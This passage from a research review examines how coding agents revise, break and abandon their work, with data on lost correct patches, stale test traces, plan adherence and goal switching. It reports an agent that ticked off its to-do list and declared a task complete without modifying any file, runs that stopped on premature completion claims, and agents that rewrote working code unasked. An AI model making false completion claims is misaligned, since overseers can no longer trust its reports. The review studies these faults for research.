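| Source of the lines | Changed within 14 days | Changed by the end of 2025 | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 8.3% | 24.1% | 0.76 |
| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% | 0.95 |
| Humans | 9.6% | 34.5% | 1 (baseline) |

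The difference for Devin was not statistically significant. For all agents combined, the hazard ratio was 0.83, but in the first two weeks, the period that GitClear's measure covers, it was 1.01. These results give little support to the idea that agent code is disposable.

The differences between agents and humans depend on giving every pull request the same weight. Rahman and colleagues show why weighting matters with a hypothetical repository of 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91 percent if every line has equal weight, but 1 percent if every pull request does. When the researchers gave every line equal weight in the real data, the differences between agents and humans were no longer significant.

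In November 2026, the same team (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab) tested how much such choices affect the result in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They ran 88 combinations of nine choices, including how to follow a line when it moves, whether a renamed variable counts as a change, and whether to compare code within or across repositories. For the supervised assistants, the choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction.

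The result for Devin depended on the choice of analysis. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent. Lines in one repository are not independent, because a single commit often changes many of them. After correcting for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. No analysis within repositories found a difference. The team also re-ran the designs of five other published studies on its own data, and in each case a single analysis choice was enough to change the result.

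### Changes made by other people

Even if it were clear that maintainers rewrote an agent's code unusually soon, this wouldn't show that the agent was inconsistent. An agent is inconsistent only if its own choices conflict with each other. If an agent picks version B and a maintainer later replaces it with version C, two different decision-makers made those choices, and each may have a stable ranking of the versions.

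Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most of the later changes to agent code under every way of counting. Many of those changes are unrelated to quality. In their earlier study, 38.3 percent of the commits that modified agent code were improvements or new features, and 35.6 percent were bug fixes. The shares for human code were similar. A bug fix suggests that the original code was wrong, but it doesn't show that the agent reversed its own decision.

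When an agent modified agent-written code, the same product, such as Copilot or Devin, had almost always written it. These changes are not clearly self-undoing, because each comes from a new run, with new instructions, possibly a newer model, and usually no memory of why the earlier run chose as it did. The original authorship is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 of the agents' pull requests and found that humans had made some or all of the substantive changes in 28 percent of them.

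Code that survives is no better as evidence of stable preferences, because it may have lasted only because nobody needed to open the file.

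## How often do agents destroy code that was already correct?

Losing a correct patch is stronger evidence of a fault than reversing an edit, since an agent may have good reason to think an edit made the code worse. If an agent writes a version that passes the benchmark's tests but later submits one that fails them, its submission is worse by the task's own standard.

The agent doesn't see the tests used to judge its patch, so it may have no way of knowing that the patch is correct. Losing a correct patch therefore shows that the run went wrong, but not why.

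### How often agents lose a correct patch

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured these losses directly. They saved the patch after every step and ran the benchmark's tests on each distinct version after the run ended, so the results could not affect what the agents did. The table covers only runs that reached a correct patch at some point, all of which used the OpenHands scaffold. SWE-bench Multilingual is a set of 300 similar tasks in nine programming languages.

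| Model | SWE-bench version | Stayed correct | Broke, then correct again | Ended incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

Only the last column counts outright losses. An agent that briefly removed its fix to check a new test would fall in the second-to-last column.

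Few of the failed runs had a correct patch that the agent later destroyed. Laguna-XS.2 lost a correct patch in about 4 percent of all its runs on the Multilingual tasks. It solved 48.0 percent of those tasks, so the losses make up about 8 percent of its failed runs. For Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, they make up about 1 percent of failed runs. The other failed runs never contained a correct patch.

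### Coherence Collapse

In a March 2026 study, Kim and colleagues started from the failures instead. They collected 16,758 trajectories from seven models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models) in three scaffolds. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. They compared each failed run with the reference patch, the fix the project's developers wrote, and sorted the failures into four groups.

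- Search: the agent opened fewer than half of the files that the reference patch changes.
- Read: it opened enough of the files but saw fewer than half of the changed functions.
- Edit-Target: it saw enough of the functions but edited fewer than half of them.
- Edit-Quality: it edited at least half of the right functions, and its patch was still wrong.

With the SWE-agent scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, 56.9 percent of the failures (914 runs) fell in the Edit-Quality group. For GPT-5 the share was 68.1 percent. In these runs, the agents had mostly found the right place in the code but failed to fix it.

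The study's largest category, Coherence Collapse, accounts for 39.7 percent of the 914 runs. In these runs, the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its own progress, in one of two ways. In Confused Thrashing (266 runs, 29.1 percent), the agent edits the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remains in the final patch. In Near-Correct Corrupted (97 runs, 10.6 percent), the agent makes an edit that closely resembles the reference patch, then overwrites or breaks it with a later edit.

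A program assigned these labels from three numbers. The first, δ, is the share of the reference patch's deleted lines that also appear in the agent's edits. The second, τ, is the share of the reference patch's added tokens that the agent reproduced. The third, k, is the number of edits to the right file. The program applies its tests in order, and the first match decides the label.

1. If k = 0, the agent never tried to edit the file, and the run is not a collapse.
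2. If δ > 0.5 and τ > 0.5, the run is Near-Correct Corrupted.
3. Most other runs with δ > 0.3 get a label for a partial or mistaken fix.
4. If k ≥ 3, the run is Confused Thrashing.
5. Anything left gets a label for some other kind of error.

This rule doesn't quite match the definitions, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent's edits survived. Three edits that all remain in the final patch and add up to a wrong fix would count as Confused Thrashing. So would the twelve-step run, if version B failed the hidden tests and neither fix resembled the reference patch. In that run the agent edits the right file five times, but fix 1 is still in the version it submits. In the GPT-5 run on two-digit years, which the study presents as a typical case, two of the four edits to the right file failed, so the run reaches three edits only if failed attempts count.

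A check by a second author, who labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the program's labels, suggests that the rule may still find too few collapses. With three broad classes, the two sets of labels agreed in 90 percent of cases, and in all ten disagreements the author labelled the failure a collapse and the program did not. κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80 with three classes, 0.71 with five and 0.68 with six. High agreement shows that the categories are fairly clear, but not that the agent's code was ever correct. The headline share also depends on the thresholds, and ranged from 36 to 56 percent when Kim and colleagues varied them slightly.

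The evidence that agents actually lost correct code is in the Near-Correct Corrupted group. Kim and colleagues compared the agent's best edit in each of the 97 runs with the reference patch. Five were identical to it apart from details such as spacing, 25 were close, 66 matched in part and one was different. All five identical patches passed the benchmark's full tests.

The study shows that agents destroyed a correct patch in 5 of 914 runs. The true number is probably higher, because a correct patch can differ from the reference, and the researchers could not reliably reconstruct the 25 close matches to test them. Cim and colleagues' method is better for estimating how common these losses are, because it counts any patch that passes the tests as correct.

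In one of the five runs, Qwen3-32B had to fix a bug in the web framework Django. A text field always added a check on its maximum length, even when it had no maximum. The reference patch adds the check only if a maximum exists, and the agent made this same change at turn 34. Fourteen steps later it tried to make the change again, but it replaced a larger block and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that stored another of the field's settings, which broke the field. The final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

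This case is poor evidence of a changed preference, although it looks like serious self-undoing. At turn 48 the agent attempted the same fix it had made at turn 34, apparently having lost track of the first one, and did it badly the second time.

### Run length

Confused Thrashing made up a larger share of Edit-Quality failures in longer runs, rising from 10.5 percent in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9 percent in the longest. The share for Near-Correct Corrupted stayed at 10 to 11 percent across all run lengths.

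Thrashing rises with run length partly because of how it is defined, since a short run has less room for three edits, and partly because thrashing makes runs longer, as Kim and colleagues point out. The flat rate of corruption is more informative. Corruption should be more common in long runs if models corrupted good patches mainly because a long record had degraded their output, or if the agent's ranking of the versions drifted a little at every step. The flat rate doesn't rule out either explanation, though, because agents in long runs may be less likely to write a near-correct patch at all.

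The sub-types come from one scaffold and from models that OpenAI and Alibaba have since replaced. On PolyBench Verified, Coherence Collapse made up 32.3 percent of 455 similar failures, so the pattern isn't limited to one benchmark. GPT-6 Luna's 4 percent in the earlier table is a better guide to current models, although it is a share of runs that reached a correct patch, not of runs that failed.

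### Forced revision

An experiment can show more about the cause than a collection of finished runs. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, 30 short Python functions to repair. The model had to revise each function three times, even if it was already correct. The researchers used six conditions to vary the information the model received about its code between revisions. They ran each function under each condition with five random seeds, for a total of 900 trajectories.

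The most striking result comes from the 150 trajectories in which the model received an accurate, up-to-date test report (a trace) before each revision.

| | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Correct at some point so far | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

In 16.0 percent of these trajectories, the agent had a correct program at some point but no longer had one at the end. Scoring the best version so far would show slow improvement, while scoring the latest version would show a sharp decline.

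Gao and colleagues describe the change with two probabilities. Let α be the chance that a revision corrects a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. If a share q of the programs is correct before the revision, the expected change is

(1 − q)α − qβ

Another revision therefore does harm on average when q is greater than α/(α + β). The second revision broke 26 of the 123 correct programs and repaired 4 of the 27 wrong ones, so β is about 0.21 and α about 0.15. The break-even point is about 41 percent, far below the 82 percent of programs that were already correct. Even a model that rarely breaks correct programs can reduce the number that work if nearly all of them were correct before the revision.

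Revision did not always have this effect. When the model learned only whether its program had passed or failed, the share of correct programs stayed at 70.0 percent, then rose to 72.0 percent. With no test results, it stayed at 68.7 percent, then rose to 70.7 percent. An ordinary agent also might not keep revising, since it can stop when it thinks it has finished.

### Stale test results

The trajectories don't allow a clean comparison of how often each kind of information causes harm, because that information also affects which programs become correct. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 27 of the tasks, starting each task from the same correct program in every condition. They asked the model for a single revision, with five seeds per condition, and allowed it to return the code unchanged. The table gives the number of revisions, out of 135, in which each model broke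 the correct program.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail result | 0 | 4 |
| Current trace | 5 | 4 |
| No test result | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as a trace | 2 | 17 |
| Stale trace from a wrong version | 12 | 34 |

The 14B model broke 34 correct programs after reading a stale trace, which listed the failures of an earlier, wrong program as if they belonged to the current one. It broke 4 after reading a current trace. This difference of 22.2 percentage points was statistically significant, but the smaller model's difference was not. Stale content probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because the 14B model also broke 17 programs after reading neutral text of the same length. The difference between stale and neutral text was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

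One task shows how stale information can lead an agent to break correct code. The function should encrypt text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet, but the original version moved it twelve. Given the correct version and a stale trace, the 7B model changed the four back to twelve with every seed. The model may have been trying to pass the tests throughout, but when it restored the twelve, it had false information about which version was failing. Someone looking only at the edits would just see the agent choose twelve, then four, then twelve again.

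Agents can also damage working code by following outdated instruction files. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects whose instruction files specified conventions that the code no longer followed. When asked to add a feature, GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. The rewrites stopped completely when the researchers added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 never rewrote existing code, with or without that sentence.

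The agent had not written this code, so its rewrites are not self-undoing. But the experiment shows that an agent can break correct code while consistently following a rule, in this case that instructions outrank what it finds in the files.

### Does a lost patch show a change of preference?

A loss is evidence of unstable preferences only if the agent had good reason to think the patch was correct when it discarded it, and often it doesn't have good reason. Suppose version B in the twelve-step run passes the hidden tests, which don't include test 7. The agent then has a correct patch at step 3 and discards it at step 5, after seeing test 7 fail. If it had reached its step limit after step 8, it would have ended with the unrepaired file, and Cim and colleagues' method would have recorded a lost solution. Yet at every step the agent could have been trying to submit a version that passes the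 tests.

Agents do a lot of checking after reaching a correct patch, which fits this uncertainty, since an agent that knew it had finished would not need to check so much. In the successful runs that Cim and colleagues examined, agents spent 48 to 63 percent of their steps after that point on verification, such as running tests. They spent only 2 to 6 percent on further edits to the source code, except for Seed-OSS, which spent 19 percent.

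But agents also edit code they have recognised as correct, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the correct fix to the code. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and comments. The agents made needless changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

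The wording of the instructions mattered more than whether the agent noticed that the bug was gone. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug before fixing it, it recognised in 79.5 percent of runs that the bug was already fixed, but it left the code alone in 65.5 percent. A second prompt added that if the bug was no longer present, the agent should report this and change nothing. Recognition barely changed, at 81.0 percent, but the agent left the code alone in 80.5 percent of runs. For GPT-5.4 mini, the added instruction raised the share of runs in which it left the code alone from 47.5 to 88.5 percent.

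Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agents have a bias towards action, probably because nearly all their training tasks required a change. One could call this a preference for editing, or a mistaken belief that only an edit counts as success. Either way it would be present from the start of the run, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent's ranking changed along the way. (The study counted needless edits, many of which may have been harmless.)

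The instruction made GPT-5.4 mini more willing to leave code alone but no better at telling whether the code was correct. When the code contained a wrong or incomplete fix, the share of cases in which the model made no meaningful change rose from 77.3 percent to 93.6 percent.

### What checkpointing recovers

A checkpoint is a saved version of the code that the scaffold can restore. If a scaffold saves a checkpoint whenever the code passes a set of tests, and refuses to replace it with a version that fails them, a later edit can't destroy the work.

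Kim and colleagues argue that this would have rescued all five runs in which the agent had written the reference patch. However, they tested the saved patches afterward and did not rerun the agents with checkpoints. They also used the benchmark's hidden tests, which an agent fixing a new bug doesn't have. Even if all the close matches were correct too, the method would recover at most 30 of the 97 Near-Correct Corrupted runs. Testing after every relevant edit could also multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

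Gao and colleagues tested a guarded scaffold with Qwen2.5-7B, allowing up to three steps per run. The scaffold rejected test results from earlier versions, accepted a new version only if it passed an additional set of tests, and otherwise kept the last good one. Of 135 runs that started from a correct program, 13 ended with a broken one under the ordinary scaffold and none did under the guarded one. All 13 came from three tasks, so the difference was not statistically significant. Of 135 runs that started from a wrong program, the ordinary scaffold repaired 100 and the guarded one repaired 93. The guarded scaffold also missed the target the researchers had set in advance, which was fewer wrong submissions without a substantial drop in correct ones.

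When a checkpoint rescues a run, the model was able to write the correct patch but failed to keep it. The rescue doesn't show why, because the scaffold restores the patch in the same way whether the agent forgot it, misread a test, made a clumsy edit or came to prefer something else.

All five correct programs that the 7B model broke after reading a current trace came from one task. In each case, the model replied only that it was done and included no code, and the scaffold treated the reply as a failed revision. This was a fault in the scaffold, and keeping the existing code would have prevented all five losses.

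It is more revealing to give the agent accurate information and let it choose. If it discards correct versions because it doesn't know they are correct, the losses should fall. For the 14B model, they fell from 10 of 135 with no test result to 4 with a current one. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for those four, but they could be due to a careless rewrite as easily as a new preference.

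## How is subgoal abandonment measured, and when is it a mistake?

Subgoal abandonment is harder to count than repeated actions, returns to an earlier state, or edits, which can all be counted from the record of a run. The record doesn't show what the agent was aiming at, so someone has to list the subgoals, decide which one each step served, and judge whether the agent reached each one. The count is also hard to interpret, because abandoning a hopeless subgoal is a good decision.

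### Finding the subgoals

The simplest source of subgoals is a plan the agent writes before it starts, but the number of subgoals then depends on how finely the agent divides the task. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared plans for 104 tasks on live websites. Plans based on expert annotations had 3.0 subgoals on average, while GPT-5 nano's plans had 5.5 in ordinary English and 4.4 in a formal planning language. About 29 percent of the English steps matched nothing in the human plan. An agent that sensibly skipped one of these steps would seem to have abandoned a subgoal.

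Some scaffolds have the agent keep a to-do list during the run. The planning prompt in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tells the agent to mark exactly one item as in progress and to tick off each item as soon as it is done. If the agent obeys, the list records every switch between items at the step where it happens. But the agent fills in the list itself, so the ticks can be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a resumed agent that inherited a nearly finished list and a project folder with no changes in it. The agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete without modifying a file. Missing ticks are also unreliable. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), 22.7 percent of the runs that required a completion marker stopped without one, and 1.6 percent stopped on a premature claim of completion.

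Another model can infer the subgoals after the run. In *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (2026), a language model reads the whole sequence of actions and divides it into segments that each serve one purpose, and a model judge labels each segment's success as yes, no or uncertain. This works even if the agent never wrote a plan, but it misses any subgoal the agent dropped before acting on it.

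The labelling model also makes mistakes. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with a human annotator's on 56 steps. The model labelled 22 steps as planning and the human 11, and their agreement was poor (κ = 0.22). Agreement is much better when the question is well defined, at least between people. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, κ between human annotators and reviewers was 0.99 on which subgoal a step targeted and 0.94 on whether the step completed it.

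### Abandonment, switching and resumption

An agent abandons a subgoal when it stops pursuing that subgoal before reaching it. It switches subgoals when it takes up a different one, whether or not it reached the previous one. It resumes a subgoal when it returns to one it had abandoned.

In the twelve-step run, suppose the subgoals are "repair the file with fix 1" and "repair the file with fix 2". The agent abandons fix 1 at step 5, switches to fix 2 at step 6, abandons fix 2 at step 8, and resumes fix 1 at step 10. The run therefore has two abandonments and one resumption, and the agent never returns to fix 2.

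The number of abandoned subgoals depends on which subgoals are listed. If the subgoal is "find an acceptable repair", the agent pursues it from start to finish and abandons nothing. If it is "make test 3 pass", the agent reaches it at step 3, undoes it at step 5 and reaches it again at step 10. *OSWorld-Pro* counts a subgoal as completed if at least one step completed it, so it would count this one as completed regardless of the reversal at step 5.

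It can also be unclear whether an agent has abandoned a subgoal or only postponed it. People's task lists have the same problem. *How do people plan digitally* (2026) followed 957 users of a planning app and classified 32.0 percent of their 24,265 tasks as abandoned. Users rarely recorded giving up on a task; they just never touched it again. A task that someone keeps postponing is different, because the person still means to do it. If the twelve-step run had hit a step limit after step 8, fix 1 would look permanently abandoned, even if the agent was about to return to it.

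### The fishing-net task

Whether the agent was right to drop fix 1 depends on how much more work fix 1 needed and how promising the alternatives were. Nobody knows these values in an ordinary coding run, but psychologists have built a task in which they can calculate them.

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, asked 30 people to fill fishing nets on a screen. On every trial, participants saw how much crab, octopus and fish was on offer and picked one. Each choice added to the net, but the net could hold only one kind, so switching to another kind emptied it first. Only a full net earned a point, and the number of trials was fixed. The offers drifted from trial to trial and sometimes jumped sharply, so a participant might want to switch because the current offer had collapsed ("frustration") or because another had become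 much better ("temptation").

Suppose a net holds 33 units and already contains 15 units of crab. The crab offer has fallen to 2 units per trial, and the fish offer is 6. If the offers stay the same, filling the net with crab takes another 18/2 = 9 trials. Switching to fish throws away the 15 units of crab, but filling the empty net takes only 6 trials (33/6 = 5.5, rounded up). Switching therefore saves three trials.

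If the net instead contains 24 units of crab and nothing else changes, persisting takes 9/2 = 4.5 trials, or 5 in practice, so switching would take one more trial. The break-even point is 22 units, since 11/2 = 33/6. Counting abandonments would not distinguish a correct switch at 15 units from a mistaken one at 24.

The crab already in the net matters here only because it reduces the work that remains. Someone who kept collecting crab at 15 units because of the effort already spent would commit the sunk-cost fallacy.

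Since real offers change, Holton and colleagues needed a better forecast than this arithmetic. Their tree-search model simulates many possible sequences of future offers and averages the number of trials that each choice would need to fill the net. If T(persist) and T(switch) are the averages for the current animal and the best alternative, the value of abandonment is

V = T(persist) − T(switch)

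An optimal agent switches whenever V is above zero. (The model only approximates the optimum, because it relies on a sample of possible futures.) To describe a real participant, the researchers fitted a curve for the probability of switching, based on the score β₀ + β₁V. The participant is equally likely to persist or switch where the score is zero, so the indifference point is

IP = −β₀/β₁

An IP of 0 is optimal. A positive IP means the participant persists too long, and a negative one means they switch too early. An IP of 3 means that switching has to save about three trials before the participant is as likely to switch as to stay.

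People persisted too long, and more so as the net filled up. As they made progress, they lost sensitivity to tempting alternatives faster than to changes in the current offer. Holton and colleagues attribute this to attention. Participants who remembered the current animal's position on the screen better than the other animals' positions tended to persist longer.

The bias was fairly stable within a person, with a reliability of 0.76 between two sessions, where 1 means differences between people were perfectly repeatable. Persisting too long can therefore be a consistent habit, and a poor IP doesn't by itself suggest that someone's preferences are unstable.

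### How language models compare with people

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a text version of the fishing game, running each 40 times. Four were general-purpose models from 2025. The fifth, Centaur, is a language model further trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. The prompt contained the rules, the contents of the net, the number of rounds left and all the model's earlier choices. The table gives averages.

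| | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too few switches to calculate | not reported | too few switches to calculate |

In the first worked case, where switching saves three trials, an average person would be about as likely to switch as to stay, and GPT-5 would usually stay. In the second case, where switching adds a trial, Centaur would usually switch anyway.

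Centaur's premature switching hurt its performance, and it filled barely half as many nets as people did. Centaur also often gave invalid answers, and the researchers resampled until it gave a valid one. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the switching. Centaur's high abandonment count may therefore reflect erratic choices that weren't based on any ranking of the three animals, rather than a tendency to give up goals too readily.

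At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left its first choice in only 10 of the 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The order of the list changed on every trial, so the model was not just picking the first item.

Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted too long by about as much as people did. When it switched, its choices were nearly optimal, which helped it fill slightly more nets than people, though the difference was not significant. The original study's data were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training. Qwen3's indifference point was also close to the human one, but it filled 4.5 fewer nets, perhaps because it chose worse alternatives after switching. Two agents can therefore be equally reluctant to abandon a goal but differ in how well they choose the next one.

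### Did the agent follow its plan?

Researchers have used the agent's plan as the standard for coding tasks, because these tasks have no tree-search optimum. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026), models wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time with the plan in their input. A program checked whether they carried out all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

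Most runs failed this check. The headline range is 22 to 45 percent of runs keeping the declared structure on three of the four benchmarks, but the detailed results include a rate of 12.1 percent for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, 42 to 68 percent of runs kept it.

Agents kept to long plans less often than short ones. On ALFWorld's household tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 36.7 percent of plans with four or five steps and 21.4 percent of those with six or seven. This could be because one missed step is enough to fail and a longer plan has more steps to miss. A constant chance of missing each step would produce a drop of about this size. Gemma-4-26B's drop from 49.6 to 4.8 percent is much too steep for that explanation.

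Not all of these failures are abandonments, and it isn't always clear that they are failures. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 percent (κ = 0.35), and the program agreed with each of them about equally well. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports a κ of 0.82 between human graders and a model judge of plan adherence on its development set. Agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on the runs and the exact question.

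The check can also miss abandonment completely. Suppose the agent in the twelve-step run had declared the plan "read the file, apply fix 1, run the tests, submit". Steps 1, 3, 4 and 12 match this plan in order and the other steps count as extra, so the run would pass despite two abandonments.

Oota and colleagues also measured plan adherence, the share of planned units that the agent completed within its step limit. It counts only units that are still needed, so an agent that finds the mug already clean has not abandoned the subgoal of cleaning it. If the agent openly revises its plan, the judge is instructed to assess it against the new plan and not to penalise a valid revision.

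That is fairer than holding an agent to its first idea, but it makes a good score easy to get. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Verified with four programs that each enforced a different kind of plan. The adherence figures come from one set of runs, and the success rates are averages over three.

| Kind of plan | Planned units completed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 29.7% | 37.2% |
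| Revised after each step | 100% | 39.5% |
| Divided into subgoals for separate workers | 16.3% | 44.2% |
| Several competing plans, best result kept | 92.7% | 40.0% |

Adherence is a poor guide to whether an agent was right to leave units of its plan undone. An agent that may rewrite the rest of its plan after each step can change its mind constantly and still score 100 percent on adherence. Agents using the kind of plan with the lowest adherence solved the most tasks. Their adherence was low partly because these plans had more units to complete (13.7 per task, compared with 3.8 for plans revised after each step).

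*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, April 2026) gave agents a plan instead of letting them write one. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The study analysed 21,120 runs of four models in the SWE-agent scaffold and scored each run on three ratios.

- Phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run.
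- Order compliance is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the right order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent does something outside the plan.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three component scores. If tests 3 and 7 already exist in the project, the twelve-step run contains navigation, patching and running existing tests, the last of which is not part of the standard plan. The run scores 2/4, 2/4 and 4/5, for an overall score of about 0.58. A run that applied fix 1 once, tested it and submitted it would get the same score, because only the first appearance of each phase counts. The score therefore detects phases that the agent skipped, but not subgoals that it started and abandoned.

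The eight plan settings show what happened on SWE-bench Verified when the researchers changed the instructions.

| Plan setting | Main result |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Baseline |
| No plan | All four models solved fewer tasks |
| No reproduction phase | All four solved fewer tasks |
| No validation phase | A large drop for GPT-5 mini, a slight one for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Small drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger one for DeepSeek-V3 |
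| Summary of changes added | Little effect, except on DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 tasks instead of 191; GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small solved fewer |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | All four solved more tasks |

DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret because it often stopped producing valid tool calls when the plan changed. This happened in 413 runs with the added summary alone.

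Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan significantly more closely in resolved runs than in unresolved ones. GPT-5 mini showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was not significant. It tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs, where it didn't need that subgoal, and follow the whole plan on hard ones, so its departures from the plan were partly a sign that the task was easy.

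DeepSeek-V3 solved more tasks and followed the plan more closely when reminded of it, even though the reminder contained no new reason to prefer one phase over another. This suggests that agents sometimes drop phases because the plan loses influence as the record grows. The other models also solved more tasks with the reminder, but their compliance scores hardly changed, so it must have helped them in some other way. *From Plan to Action* concludes that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial.

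### Persisting too long

Some of the clearest failures involve no abandonment. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that repeated the same failed interaction for more than 400 steps and never collected the rest of the evidence it needed. Early in training, the agents in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) typically used up all their time on the first two subgoals. An agent can also persist with a subgoal that has served its purpose. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps searching a topic after finding the key information. The paper calls this goal drift, a term others also use for drift away from the assigned task.

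Following a plan can also make an agent keep a subgoal it should abandon. *From Plan to Action* found some tasks that agents solved without a plan but failed with the standard one. Many of these differences were due to chance, but 4 to 16 tasks per model remained after accounting for variation between runs. In these cases, the agent followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug, wrote a faulty test, and then kept patching the code to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because it remembered the fix from training. The agent with the plan should have dropped the reproduction subgoal.

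Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment shows that an agent can score well by repeating one goal while learning little about the others. Players choose which of six potions to brew and learn the recipes by trial and error. In a version with acrobatic moves in place of potions, GPT-5 chose the same goal as on the previous trial 99 percent of the time and got 95 percent of its attempts right. In a later test of all six recipes, it got 25 percent right, because it had kept repeating one it already knew. People playing the original version repeated their goal 54 percent of the time. They got 40 percent of their attempts right while learning and 64 percent in the test. Players weren't told that a test was coming, so GPT-5's choice was reasonable if the aim was only to succeed on each trial.

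An agent can also stop the whole task too soon, which a count of switches between subgoals would miss. *Push Your Agent* (2026) asks agents to collect a set number of items and checks each item independently. Frontier agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but their success fell sharply on the 100-item tasks.

An abandonment rate can't distinguish an agent that gives up too easily from one that holds on too long, because it counts good and bad decisions to abandon a subgoal together. Suppose two agents each have 100 chances to drop a subgoal, and dropping it is the better choice in 30 of them.

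| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the subgoal when it should (out of 30) | 30 | 10 |
| Drops the subgoal when it should persist (out of 70) | 0 | 20 |
| Abandonment rate | 30% | 30% |

Agent 1 makes no mistakes. Agent 2 holds on too long in 20 of the 30 cases and gives up too early in 20 of the 70. Reporting the two error rates separately would show both faults. An indifference point alone might not, since an agent that switches almost at random can have the same indifference point as a careful agent. The slope β₁ distinguishes them because it is near zero when an agent's choices hardly depend on the value of switching.

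For coding agents, it is hard to tell which choice was better. In the twelve-step run, dropping fix 2 at step 8 looks sensible because the reported bug remained. Dropping fix 1 at step 5 is harder to judge, since a small change to it might have made test 7 pass too. A researcher could restart the run many times from step 4, making the agent keep working on fix 1 in half of the restarts and try something else in the other half. The researcher could then compare how often each half succeeds and how many steps it takes.

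## Does a high count mean that a run is going wrong?

Repeats and reversals are usually more common in failed runs than in successful ones, but the difference is modest, and part of it comes from task difficulty and the scaffold. A count also doesn't show whether the agent was learning anything as it went back and forth, so some researchers have tried to measure that directly.

### Patterns in resolved and failed runs

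In July 2026, Shu and colleagues published TraceProbe, a set of fixed rules for finding named patterns in coding trajectories. They applied it to 2,500 runs, which covered all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in five settings: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenCode with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Five of the patterns resemble thrashing.

- Search loop: at least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test run between them.
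- Re-read churn: at least three reads of the same file within ten actions, with no edit to that file in between.
- Redundant search: the same search query at least twice within ten actions.
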